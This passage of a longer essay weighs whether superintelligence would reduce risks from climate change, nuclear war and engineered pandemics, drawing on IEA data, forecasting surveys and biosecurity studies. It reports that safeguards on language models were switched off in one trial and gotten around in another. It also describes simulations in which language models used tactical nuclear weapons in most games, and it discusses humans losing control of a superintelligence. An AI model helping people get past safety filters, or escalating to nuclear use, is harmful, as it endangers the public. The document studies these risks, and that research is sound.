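The IEA's *Energy and AI* report of April 2025 estimated how much today's AI could reduce emissions through uses such as fitting more wind and solar power into grids, making buildings and factories more efficient, and finding methane leaks. According to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025), the IEA found that broad use of existing applications could cut energy-related emissions in 2035 by about 5 percent. The news site illuminem puts this at 1.4 billion tonnes.

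This estimate assumes that companies and governments adopt these tools widely. The IEA warned that nothing was then driving such adoption, and that without it the overall effect could be marginal even in 2035. In a later IEA survey, energy companies most often named a lack of digital skills as an obstacle to adoption. Scattered data and worries about privacy and cyberattacks also hindered it. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that the energy sector is adopting the tools more slowly than data centres are increasing their demand for power. However, the estimate covers only existing applications, so it leaves out anything a more advanced system might invent.

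Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, or about 1.5 percent of the world's supply. In April 2026 the IEA projected 950 TWh for 2030, and in November it raised the figure to 1,000 TWh. Data centres would then use about 3 percent of the world's electricity, and AI would account for roughly three quarters of the increase. The projection would be higher without shortages of chips and power equipment.

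The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but total energy use has kept growing because more people use AI and ask it to do harder things. Making a video or completing a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Air conditioning is still a larger source of new electricity demand than AI. The IEA expects electricity use for cooling to grow by 1,700 TWh by 2035.

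The emissions depend on how the electricity is generated. By 2030, coal should supply about half the electricity for China's AI data centres and gas about 60 percent for American ones, according to Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*. The article also cites an IEA forecast that data-centre emissions will rise 70 percent in four years. Emissions have already risen by 48 percent at Google and 29 percent at Microsoft, although both companies promote AI as a tool for sustainability (Elsayed-Ali, 2025).

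To make these quantities easier to compare, the last column below converts one year of emissions into warming, using the IPCC's central estimate that every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 adds about 0.45°C. The upper figure for data centres in 2035 comes from an article by IEA analysts in RiEnergia, an Italian energy journal, and assumes rapid adoption of AI.

| Source of emissions or savings | Billion tonnes of CO2 a year | Effect on temperature, per year |
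|---|---|---|
| All human activity, now | about 40 | +0.018°C |
| Data centres, around 2025 | 0.18 | +0.0001°C |
| Data centres, 2035 | 0.35 to 0.5 | +0.0002°C |
| Wide use of existing AI applications, 2035 | −1.4 | −0.0006°C |

On these figures, AI could prevent roughly three to four times as much CO2 as data centres emit. Both amounts are small compared with the problem. If AI saved 1.4 billion tonnes every year from 2035 to 2100, the world would end up about 0.04°C cooler. The IEA concluded that the savings could far exceed data-centre emissions and still fall far short of what is needed to address climate change.

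Economic growth could cancel much of the benefit. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 3 percent of the world's final energy consumption by 2035, if users overcame the barriers to adoption, but that AI-driven growth could raise energy demand by 1 to 4 percent that year. Government policy matters far more than either effect, because it determines how much of the world's energy is clean.

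Data centres that emitted half a billion tonnes a year for thirty years would add less than 0.01°C of warming, which weakens one argument against building superintelligence. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* warns that pursuing it could worsen climate change enough to threaten human extinction. The warning would be more plausible if data centres' electricity demand kept growing at its 2025 rate of 17 percent a year. They would then use about 11,000 TWh in 2045, a third of the electricity the world generates today. Governments might also do less about emissions because they expected AI to fix the problem later, which could add far more warming than the data centres themselves.

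### If clean energy became very cheap

Optimists can accept that the main obstacle is political and still think technology would overcome it. Countries need a climate agreement because cutting emissions costs each of them money while most of the benefit goes to others. If technology made the cuts cheap enough, countries would make them without an agreement.

The world gains from avoiding a tonne of CO2 whenever the cost is less than the total benefit, but a country gains from acting alone only when the cost is less than its own share of that benefit. Suppose avoiding a tonne is worth $200 to the world, and one country receives 5 percent of that, or $10. If the cost is $50, the country will wait for a treaty that makes others act too. If the cost is $5, it will act alone. If clean energy becomes cheaper than fossil fuel, avoiding emissions saves money, and even a country that cares nothing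 about the climate will switch.

In 2026 a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz disrupted oil shipments from the Gulf, and many countries turned to electricity and to energy they could produce at home. Sales of electric cars surged in some of the countries affected. The IEA expects renewable sources to supply half the world's electricity by 2035 under stated policies, with solar panels producing more than coal plants. Much of this shift is motivated by self-interest, and it is happening despite the failure at COP31.

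A superintelligence that designed a cheap fusion reactor could extend the process to places and industries that solar power serves badly. Fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, would work at night and in winter. To be cheap, the reactor would have to be simple to build, because most of the cost of ordinary nuclear power comes from building the plant and only a small part from fuel. Existing coal plants would be harder to compete with than new ones, because their owners have already paid for them and need only cover the running costs.

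Cheap carbon removal would change the politics differently, because a few rich countries could pay for it without persuading everyone else to stop burning fuel. It would never pay for itself on the scale required, since there is no market for 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. Removing a year's emissions would cost $4 trillion at $100 a tonne. At $10 a tonne it would cost $400 billion, about what the largest technology companies invested in 2025. Reaching $10 would require very cheap energy and machines that need little more than the thermodynamic minimum. With electricity at 3 cents a kilowatt-hour, the minimum would cost $3.60 a tonne, and ten times the minimum would cost $36.

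Even a cheap way to limit warming can be hard for governments to agree on. Aircraft could probably cool the planet for a few billion dollars a year by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, much as a large volcanic eruption does. One country could afford this alone, but the spraying might change rainfall elsewhere, and temperatures would rise quickly if it stopped suddenly. Governments would have to agree on how much to cool the planet and who controlled the programme. A superintelligence might predict the side effects much better than today's climate models, but countries could still want different climates.

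Cheap clean energy is therefore the strongest part of the optimists' case, and it makes premise 3 fairly plausible for climate change. It gives less support to premise 2, because people made solar panels and batteries cheap without superintelligence, and narrow AI can help them look for better materials and reactor designs. A superintelligence might find these sooner. At present rates, ten years of emissions add about 0.2°C of warming, which is roughly the most that bringing superintelligence forward by a decade could prevent, unless it also made large-scale carbon removal affordable earlier. This estimate assumes that emissions would stop on the day the system arrived, but in practice people would need years to build the new power plants and transmission lines.

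## Nuclear war

Warming would be most dangerous if the hunger and migration it caused led to a war between nuclear powers. In a 2023 essay, Arturo Macías argued that many other crises are dangerous because they too could lead to such a war, and that humanity should therefore develop AGI as quickly as it can. Jackson Wagner replied in the comments, and their exchange covers most of the disputed points.

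### Macías's argument

Macías first argues that smaller risks can lead to nuclear war. A financial crash, a drought or a border dispute would not threaten civilisation by itself, and trade and technology reduce the harm. But each makes war more likely, and a war between nuclear powers can escalate. He thinks that as long as the danger stays at this level, a technical or political accident will eventually start a nuclear war. In 1983, for example, the Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, may have prevented disaster by judging it a false alarm.

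Macías sees two ways out. One is for economic development to bring lasting peace. When wealth comes mainly from education and technology, conquering land brings little profit. Trade, and personal ties between the elites of different countries, make war even less attractive. From 1991 until the mid-2010s this seemed to be working. Then Xi Jinping replaced China's collective leadership with his own rule, and Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine. Because so much progress was lost in about ten years, Macías concludes that human institutions fail too often for a world with nuclear weapons.

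Macías's other way out is AI. He argues that an AGI could be the governing tool that humans lack. It would predict the effects of policies better than people do and propose political solutions that they would not think of. Because it is not human, it would have no reason to favour one nation over another, which would give it great political legitimacy. Countries that followed its advice would do so well that others would have to do the same. Macías calls this system AGI but credits it with superhuman abilities, so his argument is about superintelligence.

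He accepts that such a system might have the wrong goals. But he considers the conflict between human groups a harder alignment problem, and he challenges anyone who wants to ban AGI to propose another way out. He writes that humanity should "recklessly gamble for resurrection" because it is already on the brink of destruction. The phrase comes from economics. The owners of a nearly bankrupt bank may make wild investments because they keep the winnings if these succeed, while the bank's creditors bear the extra losses if they fail. If humanity gambled and lost, the extra losses would fall on the people who would have survived a nuclear war and on all their descendants.

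Macías also argues from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. If aliens usually destroyed themselves in nuclear wars, we would expect to see no sign of them. If their AIs usually destroyed them, the AIs would still be there and could spread from star to star. He infers that nuclear war destroys more civilisations than AI does.

Wagner replied that we would not see such AIs coming. One that started 10,000 light years away and expanded at 90 percent of the speed of light would reach us only about 1,100 years after we could first see any sign of it. Once it arrived, there might be no astronomers left here to observe it. Our existence does suggest that no such AI set out from nearby in the distant past. But an AI that served its makers faithfully could expand just as fast, so the absence of expanding AIs is not evidence about whether AGI is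 safe. At most, it suggests that few civilisations build AGI of any kind, perhaps because few planets produce civilisations at all.

### The societies that would survive

Wagner agreed that nuclear war was a serious danger. He suggested a risk of perhaps 0.5 percent a year, which he added up to 15 percent over thirty years (compounding gives 14 percent). He was not sure that this exceeded the risk of an AI catastrophe over that period. Even if the two were equally likely to kill him personally, he would not trade nuclear risk for AI risk, because nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, while a superintelligence seemed more likely to kill everyone. He would gladly accept another decade of nuclear risk in exchange for a decade of alignment research.

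Macías conceded that even the worst war between Russia and NATO would not kill everybody. He worried about the societies that would be left, which he expected to include military aristocracies, totalitarian states like North Korea, and lawless regions that their neighbours would soon invade. If civilisation needed 1,000 years to recover from a nuclear war and fought another every 150 years, it would never recover. Eventually one of these states might build an AGI, and would build it for war. He concluded that present-day humanity, and the democratic West in particular, should build it first.

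A permanent collapse into tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe, so this is a real answer to Wagner, but it is very speculative. The two time spans do not fit together well, because a society that had lost its industry could hardly build new warheads until it had largely recovered. West Germany and Japan became stable democracies soon after devastating defeats, although the occupying Americans had an intact economy to help them with. The fear of states building AGI for war also applies to the present if the great powers end up racing to build one.

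### How likely is a nuclear war?

Specialists tend to give lower figures than Wagner's. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts, 41 superforecasters and a sample of the American public for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The table gives the median answers and converts them to yearly and thirty-year risks, assuming a constant yearly risk.

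| Group | Before 2045 | Per year | Over thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| American public | 10% | 0.5% | 14% |
| Experts | 5% | 0.24% | 7% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.05% | 1.4% |

Other estimates are higher. In a 2005 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, 79 security specialists gave a median estimate of 20 percent for the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack came, but this is only weak evidence against the estimate, which implied an 80 percent chance of that outcome. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a study of emergency food from tree leaves, cites two quantitative models that put the chance of full-scale nuclear war at about 1 percent a year. That is twenty times the superforecasters' rate, and it is for a more destructive event than the one they forecast.

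The risk also changes with events. The median participant thought fighting between Russia and NATO would triple it. Experts put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25 percent and expected an invasion to roughly double the risk. They answered before several of the setbacks of 2025 and 2026, so they might give higher figures today.

At the experts' rate, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is about 22 percent over a century and 91 percent over a thousand years. This supports Macías's claim that a war will eventually happen if nothing changes. The chance of extinction is far lower. Based on the median forecasts in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the risk of nuclear extinction during a thirty-year delay to superintelligence would be about 0.2 percent according to the experts and 0.03 percent according to the superforecasters.

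More recent forecasts also support Wagner's view that AI is the greater threat to survival. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026, users of the prediction website Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent on average. AI accounted for about 3 percentage points of this, leaving about 2 for nuclear war and all other causes combined.

### Famine

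Hunger could kill far more people than the explosions. Burning cities would produce soot, and very intense fires might lift it into the stratosphere, where no rain would wash it out. It would then stay up for years, spread around the world and dim the sun. *Extinction of the human species* cites the best-known estimates of the resulting hunger, which Lili Xia and her colleagues published in 2022. They combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how much food each country would have. The table shows three of their scenarios. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

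| War | Soot, million tonnes | Direct deaths | Deaths from famine by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, Russia and others, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

These figures assume that countries stop trading food and that people eat half the grain that would have gone to livestock. In the largest war, crops would supply about 90 percent fewer calories after three or four years. But the model's population was 6.7 billion, so roughly a billion people would still be alive. Australia would do better than most countries, because its simulated wheat harvest fell only slightly or grew.

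In the middle scenario, nearly all the deaths from hunger would be avoidable. In the same models, there is enough food for everyone if people eat all the grain normally fed to livestock, waste nothing and share the food evenly across the world. Countries that had just fought or witnessed a nuclear war might not cooperate this closely. Still, plans for rationing and emergency foods could save a great many lives, and making these plans does not require advanced AI.

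Scientists disagree about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) explains that researchers at universities and civilian agencies generally predict severe cooling, while those at the American laboratories that design nuclear weapons generally do not. He suspects the laboratories of institutional bias, because a severe nuclear winter would make even a successful first strike suicidal. Scientists at the laboratories have suggested that their critics have political motives.

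A committee of the American National Academies reviewed the evidence without running its own models. Its report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), lists uncertainties at every step, including how modern buildings burn and how high the smoke would rise. The report's scenario for a large war has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as Xia's, because the committee expects countries to use only about half their arsenals. The figure of 5.3 billion deaths is therefore probably near the upper end of what could happen. A United Nations panel plans to publish its own assessment in 2027.

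Survivors would face other hazards. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) finds that soot from a large war would at first block ultraviolet light, but ultraviolet levels would later rise above normal in both hemispheres.

### What a superintelligence could do

Whether a superintelligence could prevent nuclear war depends on why wars happen. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1995 that war destroys things both sides value, so both would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would do 20 worth of damage to each. Each expects a net gain of 30 from war, so any division that gives each more than 30 is better for both. But if each believes it has a 90 percent chance of winning, each expects a net gain of 70, and no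 division can give both that much. Talks can also fail because neither side trusts the other to keep a bargain once the balance of power has changed.

AI might help with both problems. A system that both sides trusted could give them the same estimate of who would win and suggest compromises that neither had considered. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AGI could monitor arms control agreements and might let countries make binding commitments. AGI might also be less prone to the emotions and biases that distort human decisions.

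All this requires both sides to trust the system. Macías thinks they would, because it would have no national loyalties. Rendall and colleagues expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests. China would have little reason to accept the judgement of a system trained in California, and the United States would be just as suspicious of one trained in Beijing.

It is also doubtful that machines are cautious by nature. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models including GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini played against each other in simulated nuclear crises. Models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, in 95 percent of the games. All-out strategic war happened three times, and only in games with a deadline. The models' restraint seemed to apply only to total annihilation, whereas human leaders have avoided any use of nuclear weapons in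 war since 1945. These were only games, and a superintelligence might reason very differently. But fear may have helped keep humans from using nuclear weapons, so a ruler without fear would not necessarily be safer.

Better verification would make some treaties possible, but others fail for different reasons. More accurate monitoring would not have saved the New START treaty, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed inspections. The Bulgarian newspaper Trud, relaying The Times, reports that Russia suspended its participation in 2023 because of tensions over Ukraine, although neither country accused the other of exceeding the warhead limit. Putin later offered to keep the limits for another year, but President Trump said, "If it expires, it expires," and the treaty expired in February 2026.

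Missile defence would not depend on trust, but it would have to be almost perfect. A shield that stopped 99 percent of 1,000 warheads would let about ten through. A 90 percent chance of stopping them all would require about a 99.99 percent chance of stopping each one. The shield also could not stop a bomb delivered in a shipping container. Macías hopes that cheap rockets will make such shields possible even without AGI. But if a country were about to complete one, its rival might attack before it lost the ability to retaliate.

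A superintelligence could end the problem more directly by governing the nuclear powers instead of advising them. International relations would then change from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, to hierarchy. Rendall and colleagues warn that if humans lost control of the system, it could become the ruler. If one state kept control, that state could rule everyone else. Macías's solution therefore works only if the ruler is benevolent and the nuclear powers submit to it without first going to war to prevent its rise.

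### How the race could start a war

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence between the United States and China: the United States could lose, the race could cause a war, or humans could lose control of AI. The danger of war matters most for Macías's argument because it means that an attempt to avoid nuclear war could cause one.

States have sometimes started wars because they feared that a rival would soon become too powerful to resist. Superintelligence might give a country that kind of power. There are reasons to doubt that anyone would attack to prevent this: many leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks or strikes on data centres might not stop a rival's programme, and both countries leading in AI have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk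 if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. The race also raises the stakes in Taiwan, whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

A country could also fear losing its ability to retaliate. Nuclear powers put missiles on submarines and mobile launchers so that some would survive a surprise attack. An advanced AI might locate these missiles, or design a shield that could stop the few that survived. Fearon argues that countries could defeat such methods with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. He may be right, but Rendall and colleagues point out that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make leaders quick to fire in a crisis. AI is harder to count than missiles, so two rivals could both believe they were ahead, the mistake that rules out a settlement in Fearon's theory.

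Automation could leave leaders less time to think. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called "Dead Hand" to help it retaliate even if an attack had killed its leaders. Several governments have since promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but a weaker state that was falling behind might be tempted to automate the decision to launch. Adversaries can also manipulate AI systems.

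*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that current AI can already speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. Faster escalation could leave people less time to question a false warning than the few minutes Petrov had in 1983. A Foreign Affairs analysis, as reported by the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg, describes how a faked video might convince a leader that an enemy was about to strike.

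Nobody has a good estimate of how much these effects would add to the risk. For illustration, if a race doubled the experts' estimate of the yearly risk for ten years, as they thought an invasion of Taiwan would, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe would rise by a little over 2 percentage points. A superintelligence would then have to prevent all nuclear war for about ten years to make up for the risk added by the race. If it were safe and kept the peace for several centuries, the benefit would far outweigh that added risk.

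Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to gain a lead, which it could use to do alignment work and to negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes China would not attack first and would accept American terms afterwards. They find little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence now, but think it might start if it believed the United States was racing. If an American government adopted Macías's reckless gamble as policy, China would have good reason to believe that.

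### Treaties and hotlines

Governments have already removed most of the world's nuclear weapons without AI. There were more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. By early 2026 there were 12,321, according to a Federation of American Scientists estimate cited by the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg (2026). Smaller arsenals limit how many cities could be destroyed in a war, though they do not make war less likely in the same proportion.

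Recent years have gone badly, however. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START has no successor and that the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement. France plans to enlarge its arsenal, and India and Pakistan fought for several days in May 2025. Trump wants China to join any new treaty, but China, which has about 600 warheads, refuses to negotiate until its arsenal matches those of Russia and the United States. Most of this happened after Macías wrote, but it fits his view that progress towards peace is easily reversed.

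Some useful measures are less ambitious than a treaty. Williams and colleagues asked their participants to judge six. The favourite was a secure communications network that would let the leaders of all nuclear-armed states talk during a crisis, even after physical damage or a cyberattack. The median expert thought it would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 25 percent. The next was for each state to review its own forces for ways someone could use a weapon by accident, which experts expected to cut the risk by 20 percent. Experts thought all six measures together would halve the risk, and superforecasters expected a reduction of 42 percent. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, an abstract of the same research, adds that respondents considered a promise never to use nuclear weapons first relatively less important.

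Experts gave the communications network only a 15 percent chance of adoption, or 25 percent if someone spent $500 million promoting it. By their figures, the money would still be well spent. The network would remove a quarter of a 5 percent risk, so raising its chance of adoption by 10 points lowers the total risk by 0.125 percentage points. Since the catastrophe would kill at least 10 million people, this saves at least 12,500 lives on average, at no more than $40,000 each.

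Agreements about AI may also be easier to reach than limits on warheads, according to Perry World House. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping declared that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Pravda.Ru, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that American, Russian and Chinese officials discussed the subject again in November 2026. But it adds that no nuclear-armed state supported a United Nations resolution on human control of nuclear weapons in December 2025.

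Even if governments halved the risk that the experts estimated, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe would still be about 11 percent over a century. Hotlines can give governments more time but are not a permanent solution. Wagner suggested using the time to develop better institutions, such as governments that rely partly on prediction markets. Macías asked how anyone would introduce these in Russia, China or North Korea against the will of their rulers. Wagner answered that economic competition had forced both Russia and China to give up central planning, and that a better-governed West might put similar pressure on their political systems. He admitted that authoritarian leaders would resist political change much harder than economic change, because they could lose power.

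## Natural and engineered pandemics

Natural pandemics are very unlikely to end humanity, but engineered ones might, and the risk grows as biotechnology spreads. Thousands of laboratories already use the technology, and the skills that produce vaccines can also produce weapons. This makes it harder for diplomats to know whom they have to persuade than it is with nuclear weapons, which only nine governments control.

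### Natural pandemics

Even the worst natural plagues have left many survivors. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population. Smallpox killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs, who had never been exposed to the disease, in 1519 and 1520, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, or nearly 3 percent of humanity, and Covid-19 killed well under 1 percent.

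A disease that kills quickly gives its victims little time to infect others. Some people are usually resistant, and others live in places that infected travellers rarely reach. Disease also seems to be a rare cause of extinction in other species. Katherine Smith and her colleagues examined 833 recorded extinctions of plants and animals since 1500 and reported in 2006 that infectious disease had contributed to fewer than 4 percent of them.

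Humanity's long survival is evidence that natural disease, like asteroids, poses a low risk of extinction, provided that the risk has not grown. It may have grown, because people now live in crowded cities, keep billions of farm animals and can carry an infection to another continent in a day. But they also know how diseases spread, and they have vaccines, drugs and better food. It is hard to say which changes matter more, but the risk would have to rise enormously to make extinction likely. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction from a natural pathogen by 2100 was about 1 in 55,000.

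Pandemics that leave survivors are far more common. Marco Marani and his colleagues estimated in 2021, from four centuries of records, that a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 has about a 2 percent chance of occurring in any year, which comes to 45 percent over thirty years. On the person-affecting view, this risk is a good reason to want better defences soon, but it does not show that those defences require superintelligence.

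### Engineered pandemics

Ord estimates the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30, more than three hundred times the superforecasters' estimate of 1 in 10,000 for extinction. Existential risk includes more than extinction, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. One reason to fear engineered diseases more than natural ones is that a person could design them to do harm, whereas natural selection favours germs that spread, whether or not they kill. But to cause extinction, an engineered disease would still have to reach isolated communities, and nearly everybody else would be trying to stop it.

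Conservative Free Press' *AI's Next Security Problem May Be Biological* summarises a 2025 review by the American National Academies, which concluded that no AI tool could design a completely new virus and that harm from misuse would most likely be local. Scientists have since used AI to design working viruses that infect only bacteria, so the first conclusion may already need qualifying.

Biological attacks have been rare. The researcher David Manheim pointed out in an interview with Transformer that most people do not want to commit terrorism, and the few who do seldom have the necessary expertise. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo came closer than most to having both the motive and the expertise. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) recounts that the cult had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training, and that its leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse.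 Their chemical and biological attacks killed dozens of people, far fewer than they had hoped.

AI could make expertise less scarce. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The Greek news site LiFO's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπορεί να αυξήσει το ξέσπασμα πανδημιών κατά 5 φορές* reports that the typical answer was 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of expert virologists on a difficult test, but fell back to 0.4 percent with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders. The last column of the table assumes that the yearly risk stays constant.

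| Conditions | Per year | Over thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| No AI that matches expert virologists | 0.3% | 9% |
| AI that matches them | 1.5% | 36% |
| The same AI, with both kinds of safeguard | 0.4% | 11% |

Most respondents did not expect AI to reach this level before 2030. In April 2025 the non-profit SecureBio announced that leading systems had already outperformed virologists with doctorates on the test. The added risk would therefore remain even if nobody built superintelligence, which supports premise 1 more than natural hazards do. But the same respondents expected ordinary safeguards to remove nearly all of the increase, which counts against premise 2.

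### What AI could do for the defence

Radoff argues in *Existential Threats and Artificial Intelligence Solutions* that people who want to make biological weapons will keep trying whether or not they have AI. If he is right, holding AI back would deprive defenders of useful tools without removing the threat.

AI can already help detect outbreaks. On 31 December 2019, the Canadian company BlueDot, whose software scans news reports in many languages, warned its clients about an unusual pneumonia in Wuhan, days before the World Health Organization told the public. Most governments then did little for about two months, so an earlier alarm alone might have changed little. The start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens offline, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Such a tool could be valuable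 in remote clinics if independent tests confirm the claim.

AI has also sped up the early stages of designing treatments. AlphaFold has predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins, which researchers can use to see what shape a drug or antibody has to fit. In 2025 Kyle Swanson and his colleagues described a team of AI agents that, with some human direction, designed 92 small antibody fragments against the virus that causes Covid-19. In laboratory tests, two of them bound to newer variants. Neither was a finished medicine, but the work shows that existing systems can contribute to designing one.

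Other results are both promising and worrying. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to compose complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Such viruses might cure infections that antibiotics no longer can. The presenter of *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the American think tank RAND, calls an experiment of this type a powerful warning sign. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to pursue the benefits and guard against the dangers, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

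A superintelligence might go much further, designing vaccines against whole families of viruses before any outbreak began, or solving problems that human researchers have failed to solve for decades, such as developing an HIV vaccine. Such problems clearly remain unsolved partly because researchers lack better ideas, so premise 3 is more plausible for vaccine design than for building power lines.

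### Whether attackers would benefit first

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues that a deep understanding of nature can always be used for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics, for example, helped produce modern medicine and electronics as well as nuclear weapons. He expects superintelligence to speed up dangerous discoveries in general, and he doubts that alignment would prevent this. A company can train its own system to refuse dangerous requests, but armies and some open-source developers will want systems that refuse less. Once a developer publishes a model, others can also remove its safeguards cheaply. Nielsen concludes that even if every cautious developer aligned its systems, someone else would offer systems that help attackers.

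Until recently, there was little evidence on how much AI helps an untrained person. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, had reported a controlled trial with human participants by July 2025. The trial's groups had 8 to 10 members each, who wrote plans instead of doing laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger randomised trial. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that resemble parts of producing a virus. About half the participants, chosen at random, could use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The others had only the internet.

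Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference of one person means very little. More importantly, so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that about 40 percent of the AI group and 19 percent of the internet group would succeed. The 77 superforecasters and experts surveyed by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also predicted rates that were far too high, at 27 and 12 percent.

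Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success about a quarter less likely or more than twice as likely. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison. However, people with AI generally got further than people without it, and a higher share of them reached each of the 22 intermediate steps except one.

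Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that novices needed to see how to do things. But a later analysis by SecureBio and RAND, which Homeland Security Newswire summarises, found that the models had often given wrong advice. This matters for predicting the effect of newer models, because they will avoid many of those mistakes even though they will not remedy a novice's lack of practical skill.

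The results of computer-based tests are more alarming. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and his colleagues compared novices with AI to novices with only the internet. According to Scale AI, which led the research, the AI group did consistently better and beat trained experts on several tests. About 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models, despite the safeguards.

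One standard test has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts scored 22 percent on average, novices with AI 28 percent, and recent models on their own between 55 and 61 percent. So novices with AI scored only about half as high as the models did alone. People may learn to use AI better, and Hong and colleagues warn that tools for automating laboratory work could also change the results. They add that their trial made things easier for participants in some ways, because it supplied a fully equipped laboratory and did not require anyone to complete a whole project.

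### What developers report about newer models

No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of the models released in 2026. The best available evidence about them comes from system cards, in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected its upcoming models to reach the company's high-risk category for biology, meaning they might help people with no scientific background make biological weapons.

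Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, "CB-1", if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons of these kinds. The second, "CB-2", concerns new weapons and well-resourced teams. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, states that the model had probably crossed CB-1, but that Anthropic considered the risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible" with its safeguards in place. The conclusion rested partly on judgement, because the model did so well on many of the tests that they could no longer show how capable it was.

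In June 2026 Anthropic decided that a stronger model, Mythos 5, did not cross the CB-2 threshold. It found this much harder to judge than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged that a weaker model, Sonnet 5, would give limited help to people who otherwise lacked the ability, though it acknowledged some uncertainty. In July Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the finding on a later model, Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic relied heavily on labour-intensive tests by humans and asked for better tests.

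These findings do not contradict the trial. Anthropic is mainly judging what a model knows and can explain, while Hong and colleagues measured how well novices did hands-on work. The models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025. A developer testing its own products has a commercial reason to find them safe, but Anthropic reported a risk it could have played down. The trial therefore shows that novices got at most modest help from mid-2025 models, and it would be unwise to assume the same of late-2026 models.

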